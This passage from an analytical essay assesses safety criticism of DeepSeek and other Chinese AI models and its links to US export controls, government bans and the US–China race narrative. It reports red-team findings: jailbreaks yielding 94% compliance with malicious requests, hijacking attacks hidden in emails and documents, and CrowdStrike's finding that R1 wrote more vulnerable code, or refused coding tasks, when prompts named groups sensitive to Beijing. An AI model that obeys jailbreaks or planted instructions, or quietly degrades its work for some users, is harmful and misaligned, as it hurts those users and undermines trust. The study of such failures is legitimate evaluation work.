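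The two commercial findings, on cost and downloads, have little to do with safety. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* noted that the cheaper American model was GPT-5-mini. That cost advantage did not last. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, found that DeepSeek's new model cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The rise in downloads was measured from January 2025, when R1 had just come out, so a steep increase was likely. CAISI's Kimi figures also imply that gpt-oss had at least about twice as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own.

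### "Adversary AI"

In a statement that NIST published with the summary, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that DeepSeek was trailing far behind and that its weakness was more than technical and showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

A low capability score suggests less catastrophic risk, since a model that trails GPT-5 at hacking gives a hacker less help than GPT-5 would if it answered. DeepSeek's 94% compliance rate is worrying to the extent that the model is good at something harmful, so the claim that it lags far behind is mildly reassuring. Lutnick's word "foreign" is also much broader than the evidence supports, because CAISI had tested one Chinese company and the word also covers developers such as France's Mistral.

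CAISI covered this mixture of topics because President Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to study the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, security vulnerabilities and foreign influence. CAISI was more cautious than the secretary. MeriTalk reported that it called the results preliminary, said it was not endorsing any of the models it compared and warned that its methods had limitations.

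Politicians used the package to argue for a remedy they already wanted. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman from Illinois, told Axios he hoped it would win votes for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Such a ban protects government data but does almost nothing about jailbreaks, because a person planning an attack can use their own computer. The mismatch is even clearer in a security assessment published by the Tennessee State Government, in which a subcommittee listed chemical and biological risks among its reasons for keeping DeepSeek off state systems.

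### Objections to the method

In the angriest reply, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation a political hit piece. His main charge was that NIST had failed to distinguish between the app, the hosted model and the local copy, counting harmless downloads while warning about national security. This is a fair criticism of Lutnick's statement and the download figure, but not of the jailbreaking, hijacking and censorship results, because CAISI got those from local copies and local hosting does not remove the faults. Hartford also presents no test showing that the faults are absent. He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and attributes this to a smaller budget for safety training.

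Hartford was wrong that CAISI compared no other open models, because gpt-oss was one of the four American models it tested, though it left out Meta's Llama and Mistral's models. Llama had done nearly as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, so leaving it out probably widened the apparent gap between the countries. Hartford also objected that nobody tested American models for American bias. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI wrote its own censorship test because no standard one existed. The test asked about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, so a model that repeated US government talking points would have passed.

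Some of CAISI's benchmarks are private, and Hartford complained that outsiders cannot reproduce them. That is a real drawback, but private tests are useful because developers can train, deliberately or by accident, on any public test. V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but it was about eight months behind on the suite CAISI had fixed in advance, which included private tests.

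There is a better argument than Lutnick's for testing everything together. Refusal rates and capability scores mean little on their own, because the risk depends on both what a model can do and whether it will do it for anyone who asks. A team that runs both tests on the same model versions can connect the results, which readers of the January 2025 vendor reports could not do. This argument applies to refusals, capabilities and hijacking, but not to price, downloads or how to announce the results.

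CAISI's later publications were narrower. The V4 Pro evaluation covered capability and cost but did not report jailbreaking results, although V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, so its refusals mattered most. NIST's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, reported on the complaints separately, with mixed results. The model appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models, but its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models.

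### When censorship spoils code

Two of the complaints may share a cause. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike gave R1 a set of 50 coding tasks, changing only the client the model was supposedly working for, such as a financial institution in Tibet. The researchers tried 121 client descriptions and ran every task five times with each, which made 30,250 responses per model. They used the raw weights so that no filter on DeepSeek's service could affect the results. A second AI model checked the code for security flaws. It was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code on 85 responses that a human analyst also graded.

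R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no client, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative figure. The absolute increase was about eight percentage points, and most of the code for the Tibetan system was still free of severe flaws.

The Tibet figure looks less solid than the headline suggests. Each description got 250 responses (50 × 5), so 27.2% is 68 of them, and 19% is about 48 if the baseline had the same number. If the responses are treated as independent, a gap that wide has roughly a 3% probability of arising by chance, and a few such gaps would be expected among 120 comparisons. The study is more convincing because CrowdStrike found significant drops in quality for Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, subjects that anyone could have named beforehand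 as sensitive in Beijing.

The refusals are harder to explain away. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike also asked repeatedly for a more complex web application with several Uyghur references, and every version had severe flaws. In one, anybody could open the administrators' page and see users' data. A football fan club's website had much milder flaws.

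VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" Chinese regulatory compliance, which suggests intent, but CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. CrowdStrike could not determine the cause but guessed that it was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere. If R1 learned from political training to associate certain groups with bad things, it might have begun to treat them badly in general, including when writing code for them. CrowdStrike added that other models might have their own triggers. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compared the result with the behaviour of an American chatbot.

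### One problem or several?

Remler makes the strongest argument for treating the complaints as one. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party tolerates no independent centres of power, so any company can become an instrument of the state. The party could then make use of a company's data, censorship and security flaws alike. His best example is a 2021 Chinese regulation that makes companies report software vulnerabilities to the government before disclosing them to the public. If DeepSeek's engineers found a new way to hijack agents that run on their model, Chinese officials would hear of it before an American bank using the model, and spies could exploit a flaw that began as carelessness. On this view, it is naive to test the model for hijacking without also considering who governs its maker.

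He also argues that Beijing can gain leverage without acting or planning to, because once enough foreign companies have built on Chinese models, they depend on them and switching is costly. Local hosting does not remove this risk. He thinks American policy has become incoherent because Washington handles export controls, trade promotion and AI safety research separately.

This argument works well for data and censorship, where Chinese law causes the complaint, but badly for weak refusals. No Chinese official benefits when R1 gives a stranger a recipe for explosives, and Llama resisted almost as little with no ruling party behind it. Remler himself notes that Chinese regulations nominally require safeguards against biological misuse and that developers barely comply. State power could reduce this risk, since a government that can order a company to censor can also order it to test its models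 for bioweapons risks. Whether a critic sees one problem or several may depend on whether they see Beijing's power over DeepSeek as the source of the danger or the most likely way to reduce it.

One practical reason not to bundle these complaints is that mixed criticism easily goes wrong. CSIS wrote that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of harmful prompts in Cisco's test and Gemini 64%, but those were the shares that got through. CSIS also reported that DeepSeek was 11 times likelier to be "exploited by cybercriminals than other AI models", which stretches the comparison with o1 in Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) even further than TechRadar's headline did. Such errors are hard to spot in an argument that covers encryption, malware and Xi Jinping's ambitions, and they give DeepSeek's defenders an easy reason to dismiss all of it. Hartford dismissed CAISI's criticism in much the same way.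 He conceded that jailbreaks, bias and data sent to China were legitimate concerns, but still told his readers that everything beyond the code and the research was politics.

Narrow findings may have more influence on Chinese developers. When several Chinese companies moved to reasoning models, their refusal rates on a test of harmful biology questions fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao. According to Remler, the rates recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the fall. He takes this as a sign that the developers patch whatever outsiders measure, and he means it as a criticism. It is also encouraging for anyone trying to influence a Chinese developer, because the companies had a specific number to improve and nobody had asked them to answer for the Communist Party as well.

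The complaints also call for different remedies. Remler recommends security alerts from the cybersecurity agency, guidelines for cloud companies from the Commerce Department, and classified tests by the Energy Department. Some remedies work against each other. Running the weights locally keeps prompts out of China but removes the provider who might have noticed a user asking about nerve agents. Withholding the weights has the opposite effects. If DeepSeek withholds the weights of its strongest models, as the conditions it published in December 2026 may lead it to do, fewer people will be able to remove the models' refusals, but more of those who want to use the models will have to send their prompts to Hangzhou.

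## Did safety findings about DeepSeek influence American export controls?

The record from January 2025 to late 2026 suggests that safety findings about DeepSeek's models had very little influence on American export controls. Advocates of chip controls mostly cited computing power and military advantage, and Washington seems to have tightened or relaxed the controls because of trade, diplomacy and smuggling. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money, so influence over the ban would have given Western critics more leverage over the company than they have through its customers or investors.

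### What the controls restrict

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets performance limits for chips and requires a licence to sell chips above those limits to Chinese buyers. The Biden administration introduced the main rules in October 2022 and extended them in October 2023 and December 2024. *Closing the Loopholes* (Yuan, 2025) cites three aims identified by Gregory Allen of CSIS: to deny China the most advanced AI chips, to stop it from making or buying substitutes, and to protect American companies' income by letting them sell weaker chips.

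After the 2022 export rules, Nvidia designed the H800, a chip that fell just under the limit and gave Chinese companies practically the same results. Swanson and Tobin report in *Did US tech control failure spur China’s AI leap?* that officials took about a year to ban it, and Chinese companies stockpiled it in the meantime. DeepSeek says it trained its model on about 2,000 of them. Chinese organizations could also rent restricted chips, because the rules governed where a chip was shipped and not who used it over the internet. Yuan reports that Shenzhen University spent nearly $28,000 on an Amazon Web Services account to get access to two restricted Nvidia chips.

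BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of companies to which American firms cannot ship goods, software or technology without a licence, which they are unlikely to get.

BIS bases these limits on how powerful the chip is, who is buying it and where it is going, not on how a developer's models behave. Training R1 to refuse more requests would therefore not have allowed DeepSeek to obtain more chips.

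R1 seemed to do more with fewer chips, and commentators drew opposite conclusions from that. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1, argued that the controls were backfiring because scarcity was pushing Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently while American companies lost sales. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at the RAND Corporation, told Swanson and Tobin that a quicker ban on the H800 would have made DeepSeek's model harder to build, which implies that the controls worked but came too late. Both arguments concerned what R1 could do and what it had cost, and neither depended on its willingness to answer harmful requests.

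### The arguments in four documents

The fullest defence of the controls came from Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published the week after R1's release. He argued that DeepSeek's costs were not unusual. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, and DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older for much less money. He argued that companies spend the savings on bigger models, so they need more chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027.

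The rest of his argument was about power between states. If China could get millions of chips, it might put more of its AI into military uses than the United States would and take "a commanding lead on the global stage". If it could not, America and its allies would lead at least for a while, and might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI. He therefore wanted the US government to also ban sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a still-legal chip that was weaker for training models but good at running them.

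Amodei's argument in the essay did not rely on DeepSeek's weak safeguards, and he did not mention jailbreaks, refusals or bioweapons. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek as adversaries and that its staff seemed like smart, curious researchers, but he objected to the government they answer to. About a week later, he told Schneider that DeepSeek had done worst in Anthropic's bioweapons test, and they discussed the test and the export controls as separate topics.

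OpenAI (2025) did mention safeguards, in a single sentence of its 13 March submission to the White House office preparing the AI Action Plan. It wrote that DeepSeek's models "more willingly generate how-to's for illicit and harmful activities" and linked to Cisco's test. The submission does not mention that OpenAI's own GPT-4o had answered 43 of the 50 requests in that test. OpenAI gave identity fraud and intellectual property theft as examples and blamed the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American patents and copyrights, but that attitude can't explain why Meta's Llama did almost as badly as R1.

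The submission's section on export controls treats them largely as a way to win markets and does not use the safety point. OpenAI wanted as much of the world as possible to build on American AI, and it called everywhere except China and its few allies the "Total Addressable Market". Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers that set how many advanced chips each could import. OpenAI proposed keeping the tiers but removing the caps for friendly countries. In return, those countries' data centres might have to exclude Chinese equipment and any Chinese models that violated privacy or created security risks such as the theft of intellectual property. OpenAI also complained that state AI laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and asked for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. This request for fewer safety rules at home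 suggests that weak safeguards at DeepSeek were not its main worry.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reported that Anthropic also raised concerns about R1 in its reply to the same request. The White House therefore heard about the model from both companies.

A month later, on 16 April, the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). Its four main findings were that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a Chinese military company, that it alters answers to suit party propaganda, that it very probably distilled American models, and that it appears to use tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. None concerns weak refusals or help with weapons. The committee quoted an unnamed American AI executive who thought the United States was about three months ahead, not eighteen, and it recommended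 wider and better-enforced export controls. The findings on distillation and chips support that recommendation, but those on data and propaganda do not, because DeepSeek could store prompts in China and censor its answers however many chips it had.

The committee's Republican and Democratic leaders presented the report together and demanded answers from Nvidia (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025), the only company involved that Congress could summon.

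Weak safeguards matter more in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. DeepSeek accounted for a little over 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total, though some coverage attributed millions to it. Its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against a set of criteria, and write inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

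Anthropic's first argument was that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and that the danger multiplies if a developer then publishes the weights. Anthropic offered no test of a distilled model to support this prediction, but it points to the best available argument for using chip controls in response to weak safeguards. If a developer trains its models to refuse very little and publishes all of them, anyone can use each new capability, so slowing the developer down gives others more time to prepare. By this reasoning, the United States could relax the controls for a developer that withheld its dangerous models or trained them with proper safeguards, though neither Anthropic nor the House committee proposed this.

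Anthropic argued in its post that distillation lets Chinese laboratories close the American lead that export controls are meant to preserve. It added that distilling on a large scale takes advanced chips, so the accusation strengthened the case for restricting them. The argument about chips is weaker than it sounds, because Claude's answers came from servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran. DeepSeek needed its own chips only to train on those answers, and 150,000 exchanges is not much text to train on. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) noted that Anthropic had consistently favoured export controls, and it had done so before it had this evidence.

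### What Washington did with the controls

The Trump administration began requiring a licence for sales of the H20 to China in the same week as the House report. The law firm Mintz (2025) described the new limits as the administration's first chip restrictions. They could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. Officials had presumably been preparing the restriction before the committee published its report, so the report probably did not prompt it.

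The administration reversed the H20 restriction later in 2025, then opened the way to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. DeepSeek's safeguards were still weak, judging by CAISI's jailbreak test of the updated R1.

Most of the permitted chips may not have reached China. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts American approvals at nearly 900,000 chips, but approval does not mean the chips were shipped. By 30 November 2026, analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, were discussing what companies that had planned to use the H200 would do now that shipments had stopped.

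The Entity List is the clearest test of whether safety findings mattered, because a listing would have targeted DeepSeek by name. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report from June 2026. A senior State Department official had accused the company of supporting China's military and of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to get chips. The administration then held back its listing and those of more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Reuters reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies at all. As of mid-October 2026, Washington had taken no such action against the makers of Chinese open-weight models, according to *Washington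 Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

CAISI and BIS, which administers export controls, both belong to the Commerce Department, so safety findings could easily reach the officials responsible for those controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek to warn against foreign AI, but his department continued to leave the company off its export blacklist.

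BIS tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026 with a rule on remote access. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese-owned customers more than a set amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 chips, presumably because its figure is for a newer, faster model. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced.

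The rule closes the renting gap that Yuan described in February 2025, and a scandal seems to explain its timing. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary had also criticised Commerce for acting late on Megaspeed. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the Huang controversy drove the rule. BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and did not mention how Chinese models behave.

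The chronology looks like this:

| Period | Evidence about the safety of Chinese models | American chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | Security firms and Anthropic find DeepSeek's models easy to misuse | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule published in January, before these findings; no new restriction after them |
| April 2025 | House committee reports on DeepSeek, with no main finding on refusals | Licence required for the H20 |
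| Rest of 2025 | CAISI finds that the updated R1 answers 94% of malicious requests with a jailbreak | H20 restriction reversed; DeepSeek approved for the Entity List but not added |
| January–October 2026 | CAISI reports on V4 Pro without refusal tests, and on GLM-5.2 with mixed results | H200 exports permitted; DeepSeek still not listed |
| November 2026 | An outside risk assessment commissioned by DeepSeek appears | Remote-access rule; H200 shipments halted |

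The timing of the controls is roughly the opposite of what safety findings would have supported. Had the findings informed policy, Washington should have tightened the controls after the worst results and considered relaxing them after better ones. Instead, it let H20 sales resume in the year that produced the most damaging tests of R1, and it issued its strictest rule in the month when DeepSeek's first outside risk assessment appeared. BIS officials may still have read Cisco's findings, and the safety findings may have helped advocates of restrictions by making DeepSeek look worse in general. But an influence too weak to show in any of these decisions would give critics little leverage over the company.

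White House adviser Kevin Hassett said in late November that Washington would tighten export controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips.

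### What CAISI measured in 2026

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, which NIST published on 1 May 2026, measured the gap between Chinese and American models, which chip controls are supposed to affect. From the tasks each model solved, CAISI estimated both the model's ability and each task's difficulty, and put every model on one scale. A model 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro about 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)). V4 Pro would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

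V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. That gap is close to Amodei's estimate of 7 to 10 months for V3 in January 2025, though he used a different method. If both figures are about right, the controls had not changed the gap much in fifteen months. The V4 Pro result also makes the three-month gap quoted by the House committee look like an exaggeration.

The eight-month lag does not show whether V4 Pro would help someone attack a power station. The evaluation's hacking test measured skill, and V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of the challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI did not test whether the model would refuse harmful requests, so it could not say how much of that skill a malicious user could obtain simply by asking.

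CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, covered both skill and safeguards. Z.ai is the company formerly known as Zhipu. Its model matched GPT-5.2, about six months older, in overall ability and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, about four months older, at hacking. CAISI put its safeguards through several tests:

- It tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and none of them worked. Attacks that an automated system tailored to the model did work in the end, but they needed more attempts than against other open-weight models.
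- It sent 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, with and without jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way.
- It set 10 tasks that involved building working exploits, without stating any malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused.
- It asked sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and in more detail.

The comparison probably favors the American models a little, because CAISI left their makers' outer filters on for the safeguard tests but ran GLM-5.2 from bare weights on its own servers. A careful attacker would also face each model under those conditions. CAISI warned that its figures are a lower bound on misuse, because it tested misuse only through prompts.

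The results complicate Anthropic's prediction about distillation, though it holds up better on biology. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named Z.ai among six Chinese companies linked to large-scale distillation of American models. If the agencies are right, a developer that distils can still train a model to resist hijacking and refuse overt hacking requests.

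Officials had no obvious way to use either evaluation in export policy. Supporters of chip controls can cite the eight-month capability lag as evidence that the controls work, while opponents can call it a poor return for the lost sales. The GLM-5.2 results could have shaped a policy that distinguished between developers, but BIS does not have one. Published accounts of the November rule give loopholes and diversion as its grounds, not test results.

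### Bans on government use

Safety criticism was more likely to affect procurement than export controls, because an agency can act on a finding about a model by not using it. CSIS used Cisco's result to argue for a ban on DeepSeek under the TikTok law, not for tighter chip controls. It also saw the missing guardrails as diplomatically useful. Many governments privately accept that the app is risky but fear angering Beijing, and a general ban on AI models that neglect safety would let them act without singling out China.

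The first American bans came too early for the safety tests to have caused them. The House of Representatives told its staff around 30 January 2025 not to install DeepSeek, and NASA sent its memo on 31 January, the day Cisco published its test results, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). NASA told its staff not to share agency data with DeepSeek or open it on government devices. Senate bill 765, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would require the White House budget office to draw up standards for removing the app and any successor from High-Flyer.

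The broadest ban came from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order is dated 24 July 2026, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June, and DHS made it public in October. DHS mainly cited the storage of user data in China, the Chinese government's legal access to that data, and security flaws. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* adds that DHS also warned of "inaccurate, biased, or harmful content". That warning is the closest any of these American measures comes to safety researchers' complaints.

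The order covers more than its evidence supports. It includes other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, which may never send a prompt to China, so DHS needed evidence about the models themselves to justify removing such products. DHS said the models might contain malware or other flaws, but it cited research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). CAISI's hijacking results and CrowdStrike's work on insecure code would have been much more relevant, but DHS does not appear to have relied on them. Federal contractors must now check whether they have used anything built with DeepSeek and report it within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

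On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed extending the restrictions to all Chinese AI models in federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They warned that Chinese models might acquire functions "that conventional security evaluations may miss", in the words of Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The warning may be right, but a developer cannot answer it by doing well on a test. In July, Z.ai's model withstood every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, but the proposal would exclude it along with DeepSeek's models.

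## Does criticising Chinese developers strengthen the idea of a US–China race?

Criticism of DeepSeek probably adds a little to the idea of a US–China race, but the idea is older than DeepSeek, and its main promoters rarely mention safety tests. The worry still matters, because if it is right, an accurate test result could make American AI less safe. Three things would have to happen:

1. A tester finds that a Chinese model answers harmful requests, and the press turns the result into a story about a reckless rival.
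2. People with political influence conclude that America must build the most advanced AI before such a rival does.
3. American companies and officials argue that safety rules at home would slow the country down and let China win.

A researcher who only wanted DeepSeek to test its models properly would then have helped weaken the rules for American laboratories without making DeepSeek any more careful.

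### How much evidence there is for each step

The press turned some tests into stories about a rival, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented CAISI's results as "American vs. adversary AI". Many other stories only warned people about a popular app, and their readers were more likely to delete it than to demand a national effort to beat China.

It is much harder to find anyone who argued that America must win the race because DeepSeek is unsafe. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, said that R1 showed the race was very competitive and that President Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. R1's capabilities impressed him, and he could have said the same if it had refused every harmful request. Lutnick boasted that DeepSeek was far behind, which gives the US little reason to speed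 up. OpenAI's submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, but only one sentence covered DeepSeek's compliance with requests for help with crime.

A rival's carelessness does matter in one argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that "a healthy lead" would let the United States use some of its advantage to make advanced AI safe (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A careless competitor close behind would make slowing down for safety work more dangerous, so evidence that DeepSeek neglects safety makes the lead look more valuable. But Aschenbrenner published this seven months before R1 came out, so his case for a lead did not depend on criticism of that model.

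The idea of a race also influenced safety criticism of Chinese developers. The Trump administration's 2025 plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", directed CAISI to study adversaries' AI systems. Winning the race was already official policy when the government ran its best-known tests of DeepSeek.

There is far better evidence that race talk weakens caution at home. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI has used the same argument against rules on copyrighted training data.

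The clearest case came in May 2026, when Trump postponed an executive order on the day he was due to sign it. The order was to set up a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the order to worries about the hacking ability of powerful systems such as Anthropic's unreleased Mythos. Trump said America was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

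Sacks had left his official post by then but kept his influence. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) cites a Politico report that he told Trump the voluntary checks would become a licensing system in practice. An unnamed source quoted by Lawfare gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". So China may have been the reason Trump backed off, or only the most presentable excuse. Either way, the argument was about America's lead and did not depend on any Chinese model's safety test results.

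### Why some researchers call the race a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has written about "arms race" language in AI since 2018, concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, list what a real race would probably involve. They don't see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race, and they say China is not talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

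Transformer, whose article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with its editor Shakeel Hashim and others, gives more detail about China:

- The AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for the technology, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is about spreading AI through the economy.
- The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.
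- The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need.

A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the real race is among American companies. On this view, many of those promoting the story of a race with China gain from it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the story a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. Transformer reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

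The danger is that belief in a US–China race could cause one. If American officials act on it, Chinese leaders may feel that they have to race too, and both sides would then have less time for safety research, more secrecy and more reason to cut corners. Because each side would be reacting to the other, even a small push could matter a great deal. This is the best reason to worry about headlines that make DeepSeek look like a national menace.

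Parts of the argument are less convincing. China's public statements are weak evidence about the plans of a secretive state, and Liang and other Chinese chief executives do say they want to build AGI. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI, but DeepSeek has since raised more than three times Zhipu's total in a single round. Even if the theory that the race is a fiction is right, the blame falls mostly on lobbyists. Transformer's history of the narrative covers newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, a national commission, think tanks and essays, but no safety tests of Chinese models. Hashim himself has criticised DeepSeek for its silence on safety testing.

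Safety advocates did help build the idea of a US–China race, though mostly by means other than criticising Chinese developers. Amodei wanted democracies to restrict their rivals' access to chips while building quickly themselves. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's approach. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Safety advocates' forecasts that AGI would arrive soon and give the winner a lasting advantage probably did more to strengthen the idea of a race than all the jailbreak tests of DeepSeek combined.

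### How the criticism sounds in China

The most direct evidence of harm comes from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House published its Action Plan. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, recalls a Chinese participant saying that the plan opened by declaring a race for "global dominance", and that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but the harm is plausible, because a Chinese engineer who asks for more testing has a weaker case if colleagues can reply that the Americans are racing. However, the participant was complaining about a US government slogan, not about criticism from Western testers.

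Chinese officials have also suspected that American talk of safety is really about chips. A former Biden official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first rebuffed the idea of talks on AI risk, partly because it was unhappy with export controls. When the two sides met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reports in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that by 2026 an op-ed in Chinese state media was accusing Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

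Some critics of DeepSeek have made that accusation easier to believe. Anthropic's February 2026 post on distillation both warned about missing safeguards and argued for chip restrictions. On 14 May, while Trump was meeting Xi in Beijing, the company published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. A Fudan University centre in Shanghai summarised it as a warning that Chinese laboratories could use distillation, foreign data centres and loopholes in export controls to come within months of American models. A Chinese official who read both documents could reasonably conclude that Anthropic's safety concerns and its wish to keep China behind were part of one campaign.

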